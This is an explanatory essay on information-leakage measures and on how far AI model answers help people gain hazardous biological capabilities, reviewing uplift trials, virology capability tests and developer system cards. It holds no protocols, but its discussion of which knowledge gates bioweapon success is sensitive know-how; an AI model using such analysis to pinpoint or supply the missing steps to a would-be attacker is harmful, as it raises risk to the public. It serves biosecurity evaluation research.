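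A provider could also solve this problem by naming the door as the forbidden answer instead of the code. Gain functions are more useful when several guesses would satisfy the adversary. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) describes a database with a 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. An adversary who wants the whole database gains 10 of its 10,000 bits. One who wants a particular user's password gains 1.016 bits out of 10, and one who would accept any user's password gains all 10.

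Gain functions can also account for the number of guesses allowed and penalties for wrong ones. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare a program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight with one that always reveals everything except the last three binary digits. For a long secret, an adversary with one guess has about a 1/8 chance of being right with either program. With three guesses, the chance stays at about 1/8 for the first program but rises to 3/8 for the second. The order reverses if wrong guesses are penalized. Suppose a right guess gains 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and the adversary may decline to guess. With the first program, the adversary guesses only when the secret is revealed, for an expected gain of 1/8. With the second, guessing would lose 3/4 on average, so the adversary declines and gains nothing.

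Smith (2014) shows in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum* that leakage under any non-negative gain function equals min-entropy leakage about some second secret correlated with the first. Some gain functions in this literature may seem arbitrary or contrived, but an analyst who dismisses one as unrealistic also has to rule out the corresponding correlation, which is hard to do for knowledge that other people are still investigating.

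### A limit for every prior and gain function

A provider that knows neither the adversary's beliefs nor what the adversary wants can still calculate a limit, called the min-capacity of the policy:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ p(*y* | *x*).

To calculate it, the provider takes the highest probability that each reply has under any secret and adds these up. The result is the highest min-entropy leakage that any prior can produce. Alvim and colleagues proved that leakage under a non-negative gain function never exceeds it either, whatever the prior. The proof is short. For any guess *w* and reply *y*,

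Σₓ p(*x*) p(*y* | *x*) g(*w*, *x*) ≤ maxₓ p(*y* | *x*) × Σₓ p(*x*) g(*w*, *x*) ≤ maxₓ p(*y* | *x*) × V_g.

Adding this up over the replies shows that the expected gain grows at most by the factor Σ_y maxₓ p(*y* | *x*).

A truthful yes/no answer has a min-capacity of log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit, so it can at most double what any adversary expects to gain. If the answer is true only three times in four, it can multiply that expected gain by at most 0.75 + 0.75, or 1.5.

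This result is a good defence of counting bits. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, states the theorem and also states that, for a policy that always gives the same reply for the same secret, min-capacity equals the highest mutual information that any prior can produce. For Smith's programs, these maximums are 61 bits and 9 bits, which ranks the programs correctly. His example therefore counts against measuring mutual information under a single prior, not against counting bits in general.

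The limit also covers secrets that nobody has thought of. If a reply depends on one fact and the adversary wants to know another, the leakage about the second fact cannot exceed the capacity of the reply, whatever the connection between the two. Naming tomorrow's first bus can leak at most 4 bits about the code, even to someone who knows that the code came from the timetable. In the example of the two committee votes, each exact report has a capacity of 1 bit about the votes themselves. The two reports together can therefore leak at most 2 bits about anything, including whether the members agreed. (Smith adds a historical correction. Dalenius defined disclosure as anything that a release helps a reader to learn, but he advised against trying to eliminate it.)

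Because of this generality, every answer uses up the budget, including answers about buses. A limit on ratios also treats a rise from one in a billion to one in a million as far worse than a rise from 1/2 to 1. This kind of result led Glukhov and colleagues to weight the log-ratio. For the same reason, Alvim and colleagues also study the difference between the two chances, and suggest as a rough rule that leakage matters only when both the ratio and the difference are large.

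The theorem does not cover an adversary who can be penalized, because it requires non-negative gains and a penalty is a negative gain. Suppose again that a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains. A novice would not try to guess the code and so expects to gain 0, which makes any later gain infinitely many times larger. The provider can fix this by adding 1 to every gain, so that none is negative. With a capacity of *c* bits, the novice's expected gain, excluding the added 1, is then at most 2ᶜ − 1, or 0.07 at 0.1 bits.

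A provider can sometimes compare two policies without calculating how much each leaks. Smith describes a theorem under which policy A never leaks more than policy B, for any prior and any gain function, exactly when someone could produce A's replies from B's without knowing the secret. For example, the vague reply "10 or 11" never leaks more than the exact code. Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. In one of Smith's examples, the secret is one of three equally likely people, two men and a woman. Policy B makes it easier to name the person, with a success rate of 50% against 47% for policy A, but policy A makes it easier to name the person's sex, at 69% against 67%.

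### Average and worst-case guarantees

Issa and colleagues reached the same formula by assuming that the adversary wants to guess some property U of the secret, and that the provider does not know which. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the replies can raise the chance of guessing U, over every possible U. It equals min-capacity when the adversary considers every value of the secret possible. Issa and colleagues proved that it stays the same if the adversary chooses U after seeing the replies, needs only an approximate answer or may guess several times.

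Maximal leakage is never lower than mutual information and can be far higher. For a secret with two equally likely values, a yes/no answer that is true 52.5% of the time carries 0.0018 bits of mutual information but 0.07 bits of maximal leakage. The 0.07 bits correspond directly to the 5% rise in the adversary's chance of guessing the secret, from 0.5 to 0.525.

Maximal leakage is still an average over replies, and Issa and colleagues say they assume a designer who tolerates a small chance of full disclosure. A policy that reveals the code one time in a million, and otherwise reveals nothing, has a maximal leakage of only 0.00002 bits.

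Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each reply separately. The pointwise maximal leakage of a reply *y* is

log₂ maxₓ [ p(*x* | *y*) / p(*x*) ].

Under the one-in-a-million policy, 4 bits leak when the reply states the code, however rare that reply is. Saeidian and colleagues also compare two policies for a secret with three equally likely values, A, B and C. The even policy names the true value two times in three and each of the others one time in six. The uneven policy always gives reply 1 for A, gives reply 1 or 2 with equal probability for B, and gives reply 2 or 3 with equal probability for C.

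| Reply | How often it occurs | Chance that the best guess is right | Pointwise leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even policy, each reply | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Uneven policy, reply 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Uneven policy, reply 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| Uneven policy, reply 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1.58 |

Both policies have a maximal leakage of 1 bit and give the adversary a 2/3 chance of guessing correctly overall, but only the uneven policy can make the adversary certain. For a harm that one person can cause alone, a provider should prefer the even policy.

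Suppose a limit on each reply allows exceptions with a small probability δ. If someone merges a rare, revealing reply with a common one just below the limit, the merged reply may exceed the limit much more often than δ allows, even though merging gives the adversary no new information. Saeidian and colleagues define a stricter guarantee that avoids this problem. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) applies the pointwise measure to published counts.

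### Information that takes work to extract

All of these measures assume an adversary who instantly sees everything that follows from what they know. Such an adversary learns nothing from hearing the factors of a published number. For example, 89 and 97 are the only two primes whose product is 8,633, so the factors have no remaining entropy once the number is known. Stating them leaks nothing by mutual information, min-entropy leakage, maximal leakage or IIL.

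A real person has to search for the factors. Someone who divides 8,633 by each prime in turn reaches 89 at the 24th attempt, while checking the answer takes a single multiplication. Every two extra digits make this kind of search roughly ten times longer. Better methods exist, but widely used encryption relies on nobody having published one that is practical on ordinary computers for well-chosen numbers of many hundreds of digits. An answer that gave the factors of such a number could save an adversary years of work, even though its measured leakage would be zero. The same may be true of some hazardous conclusions that follow from published papers but are hard to find and put together.

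The problem is smaller in experiments than in theory. Glukhov and colleagues take the prior from a small language model, whose probabilities don't reflect everything that its knowledge implies. If that model gave the correct factors a low probability before a reply and a high one afterwards, the gain would count towards IIL. But the rules for adding up leakage assume that beliefs change only with new evidence, and a real adversary's beliefs also change with further thought.

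The usable information of Xu and colleagues does allow for such limits. If H_𝒱(*S*) is the lowest average of −log₂ q(*s*) that the adversary's prediction methods 𝒱 can reach, where q(*s*) is the probability given to the true secret, the usable information in a reply *Y* is

I_𝒱(*Y* → *S*) = H_𝒱(*S*) − H_𝒱(*S* | *Y*).

Suppose someone picks one of sixteen large primes from a public list, multiplies it by a prime not on the list, and publishes the product. The secret is which of the sixteen they picked. A user can test a prime by dividing the product by it, and the model tells the user which prime is the right one.

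| Divisions the user can afford | Chance of naming the prime without the model | Usable information in the model's answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 2.69 |
| 8 | 9/16 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The same answer is worth 4 bits to one user and nothing to another, although both have the same published number. Its value also falls as computers improve.

Usable information does not measure the time that an answer saves. If a user has nine days and the calculation takes ten, the answer receives the full score, just as it would if the calculation took a thousand years. Newer measures do not fill this gap. Maximal guesswork leakage and pointwise maximal leakage both assume an adversary with unlimited computing power, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still relies on usable information.

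### What a provider would have to supply

Min-entropy leakage, maximal leakage and related measures require the probability of each reply under each possible secret. A provider can measure these probabilities when the secret is a code, because it can change the code and record the replies, but it cannot change a fact of chemistry. Experts could list rival answers to a dangerous question and assume that the model would state whichever was true, but the calculated leakage would then depend on that assumption instead of a measurement.

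Even for a secret that the provider can change, free text makes the measurement impractical. Issa and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows at least in proportion to |𝒴| / (θ log |𝒴|), where |𝒴| is the number of different replies and θ is the probability of the rarest secret. This expression is about 1.2 million for sixteen equally likely codes and a million possible replies, and astronomically large for 100-word replies. A provider could first sort replies into a few groups, but sorting can hide leakage and never adds any, so the result would only be a lower limit.

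Calculating pointwise leakage also requires a prior probability for the answer users least expect. Like IIL, pointwise leakage grows without limit as that prior shrinks, from about 10 bits at one in a thousand to about 30 bits at one in a billion. Nobody knows what prior a typical novice has, and novices may never have considered the correct answer.

To define a gain function, someone has to specify how far each partly correct attempt would get. A few specialists could probably do this for a particular process, at least roughly. But a full table of gains would show which pieces of knowledge determine success, so the provider would have to guard the table as carefully as the knowledge itself.

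A leakage limit based on the number of possible replies can be set without expert help. A model that can say only "yes", "no" or a fixed refusal leaks at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits per answer, for every prior and every non-negative gain function, but few people would pay for such a restricted model.

Usable information is the easiest of these measures to apply to hazardous knowledge. Experiments like those of Glukhov and colleagues already provide most of what researchers need to calculate it, and researchers would only have to set a limit on the adversary's computing power. But usable information measures how well an adversary can predict an answer, and only trials with people can show whether someone could act on that answer.

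## From information to the ability to cause harm

Suppose the secret code opens an old lock with a stiff dial, and a beginner who knows the code has a one in five chance of opening it in a single attempt. Leakage measures track what the user believes about the code, but the lock's owner cares whether the user can open it. A model's answer can help the user by supplying a missing fact, settling a choice between known options, putting a practised skill into words, or providing finished work such as a program. The table gives an example of each, with invented figures for the coaching and the motor.

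| What the answer supplies | What the user knew beforehand | IIL about the code (bits) | Chance of opening the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact: the code is 11 | Nothing | 4 | 1.25% to 20% |
| Choice: the code is odd | It is 10 or 11 | 1 | 10% to 20% |
| Skill: how to work the dial | The code | 0 | 20% to 50% |
| Finished work: a program for a motor that turns the dial | The code | 0 | 20% to 95% |

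Help with choices is the easiest to measure, because researchers can list the options and ask for a probability for each. The WMDP experiments measured only this kind of help. Help with missing facts is harder to measure, because nobody knows a typical novice's prior for them.

A provider could add "how to work the dial" to its list of forbidden answers. Leakage would then include the part of the skill that can be put into words, but not the practice a user needs to follow the advice. A finished program counts as zero leakage if the user could have written it with unlimited time, unless the measure accounts for limited computation.

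*ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a harmless example of finished work. A language model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model corrected errors in the robot's commands after seeing the error messages, and all three runs in a real laboratory made the intended product. The user of such a program doesn't need the skill that the robot replaces, but still needs the robot and the laboratory.

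### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University studies why states and terrorists have struggled to develop biological weapons. She emphasises tacit knowledge and how programmes are organised, and discusses both in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

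According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of her argument, even a thorough understanding of civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into weapons expertise. Much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share practices and learn from one another. On this view, AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

If she is right, many of the measured bits add little to a person's ability to cause harm. Someone who could work the dial only one time in a thousand would gain almost nothing from learning the code. The history is good evidence that written knowledge was not enough for past programmes, but it is weaker evidence about people with language models, because those programmes had no adviser to discuss each failed experiment with as it happened.

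Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They use cases such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb to identify what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that language models can describe these elements in words. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes get past the barrier, but not how many others tried and failed. The case also involves chemistry, so it is weaker evidence about work with living material.

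Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, a narrower objection that is harder to answer. If they are right, the difficulties of large weapons programmes are a poor guide to how hard the easiest attack would be, and a novice would be most likely to attempt that one. Their case rests mainly on the judgement of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so it needs testing with novices.

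### Models that can troubleshoot

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025, measures some of the practical knowledge that people usually gain in the laboratory. Its questions cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties in early 2025.

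Novices also benefit. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, they scored 27.7% on the VCT with models and 5.1% with the internet alone. (The study's overall figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Average accuracy, after statistical adjustment, rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times.)

These results are strong evidence that models can help with questions that used to require experience. But test-takers had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, which allows between 16 and 1,024 possible answers. The test therefore measures how well people choose among written options. Someone in a laboratory must first notice that an experiment has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

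### A trial in a physical laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such advice helps novices do the work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

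The three tasks in the core sequence were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

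The 95% confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success to about a quarter or raised it to about two and a half times as much. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

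Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with none. The estimate applies to one task, not a whole project. If a project required three tasks in sequence and AI models independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, they would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. However, the statistical model's direct estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

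The finding of no significant difference on the core sequence rules out very little, because the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect. Its designers expected models to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the tasks proved much harder. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, taking completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, taking completion to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

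The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. Models could be more or less helpful with those tasks than with the ones tested. The trial cannot show how much models help experienced people, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

### Wrong advice or missing skill

Two results count against tacit knowledge as the explanation for the low completion rate. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, although the designers had expected that task to be difficult because it depends on practised handling. Participants with models also had trouble with the computer-based part of DNA assembly, where a text adviser should be most useful.

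Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested DNA fragments had requested the right ones. But many had requested several, and the notebooks showed that only 33 used the right combination in their last attempt. Of these, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

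The success rate at the practical step was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who made the right choice may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, 31 of the 60 were working from a wrong choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

This matters for leakage because IIL can score a choice among supplied materials. Bad advice would have scored close to zero, and that score would have correctly predicted that the participant would not succeed. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. That is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with these models.

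### What developers report

Developers' own studies mostly ask people to write plans, which human graders then score. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found such a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

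Anthropic has since tested people with more expertise. According to the system card (the report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with that model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with the internet alone. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) gives average scores of 0.64 with models and 0.37 with the internet alone, from testing of 33 people. Graders considered no plan fully workable. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers two uplift trials, one on creative biology and one on virology protocols.

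These figures are self-reported, and the ratios are hard to compare with those from a laboratory. If full marks are 1, a group that starts at 0.37 can improve by a factor of at most 2.7, while a group that starts lower could improve by a much larger factor. The Mythos Preview result is an improvement by a factor of 1.73, or 43% of the way from 0.37 to full marks. The studies do show that models help trained biologists write better plans, which the trial with novices could not have shown.

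In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have expertise.

### Do knowledge scores predict success?

The models in the laboratory trial were among the best available on biology tests, yet people using them completed the core sequence no more often than people without them. This is weak evidence that a model's scores and its users' success are unrelated. To measure the relationship, researchers would need a separate group of people for each of several models with different scores. The trial let participants switch between models, so it provides only one comparison.

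Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many people would finish, predicting 27% with models and 12% without. But the ratio of their predictions, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so they may still have been right about the relative benefit.

A model's test score can overstate how much it helps a person, because the person has to get the knowledge out of the model. In one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, but novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored only 25.3% with models. Tests also tend to be less messy than laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to score plans for DNA work and warns that it does not measure whether models improve results in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks because existing tests may miss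 the failed experiments and ambiguous images of daily work.

Tests can understate ability too. The robot programs in *ABC-Bench* succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation. The study attributes this to people in the laboratory returning errors to the model until the program ran, whereas the model didn't always check its work in the simulator.

### Upper bound or early warning

For some harms, leakage limits how much an answer can help. Alvim and colleagues proved that a policy with a capacity of *c* bits can multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most 2ᶜ. In the lock example, stating the code has a capacity of 4 bits and multiplies the chance of opening the lock by 16. But their theorem assumes that the answer only helps the adversary choose among actions, not perform them better. Coaching multiplied the chance by 2.5 and the motor multiplied it by 4.75, both with no leakage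 about the code, so leakage is not a general upper bound on uplift.

The user's final belief can provide a firmer limit on the chance of success. If only the right code opens the lock and the user has one attempt, even good coaching cannot raise that chance above the chance of picking the right code. A provider can use this limit when it knows that success requires a particular fact. The limit fails if another method works without that fact, or if a program can try all sixteen codes.

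Leakage is more promising as an early warning. Researchers can test each new model in an afternoon on the questions whose answers misled the 2025 participants, whereas the trial took eight weeks in a laboratory. A rise in correct advice would suggest that one obstacle was gone. A low score would not show that a model was safe, because the model might still help with skills or finished work.

A high VCT score also doesn't show how close the danger is. Models were already beating virologists on the VCT before the trial began, but the trial found at most a modest benefit. The high scores may have been an early warning or a false alarm, and only further trials can show which. Even a clear laboratory result wouldn't establish how much the risk of an outbreak had changed. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*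 thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is an informed guess about the many other obstacles to causing one.

### Measuring both in the same people

A study could measure leakage and task success together by using a harmless laboratory task whose outcome depends on a few decisions. For each decision, participants would assign a probability to each option before using their sources and again before starting the practical work. The change in the probability a participant assigned to the correct option would measure that person's leakage, and the finished product would show whether they succeeded.

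Zhang and colleagues came close to this on computer-based tasks, where they recorded participants' best guesses and confidence at regular intervals. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, their answers scored about 45% on average. Researchers would therefore need to record how much probability people gave to each option, not just how confident they felt. They would also need to set a minimum probability for each option, such as 1%, to keep the leakage finite.

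Showing people the options could itself teach them something, so the researchers should leave some participants unquestioned and check whether they do equally well.

To find out what kind of help matters, the study could randomly divide people into four groups:

| Group | Sheet with the correct choices | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

If the sheet alone helped people as much as the model did, and having both helped no more than the sheet alone, the model's benefit would probably consist of facts and choices, and leakage would be a reasonable guide to uplift. If people with both did much better than people with the sheet alone, the model would be providing something that leakage about those choices doesn't measure.

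Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key research paper for a long virology task, and the group with models did no better (53.4%, compared with 58.2% without models). This fits the idea that models had mainly been helping people find information. But it is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

A further group could receive a written account of the skill itself. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a harmless experiment of this type in teaching. Novice tutors were randomly given different written versions of expert tutors' tacit knowledge, and then responded to students' mistakes. Tutoring by text suits this method because the skill consists of words. A laboratory version would show how much of a manual skill can be conveyed in writing.

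The task must also be easy enough for some people to finish without help. With the usual standards (80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level), detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% requires roughly 320 people in each of two groups. Detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% requires about 55 per group.
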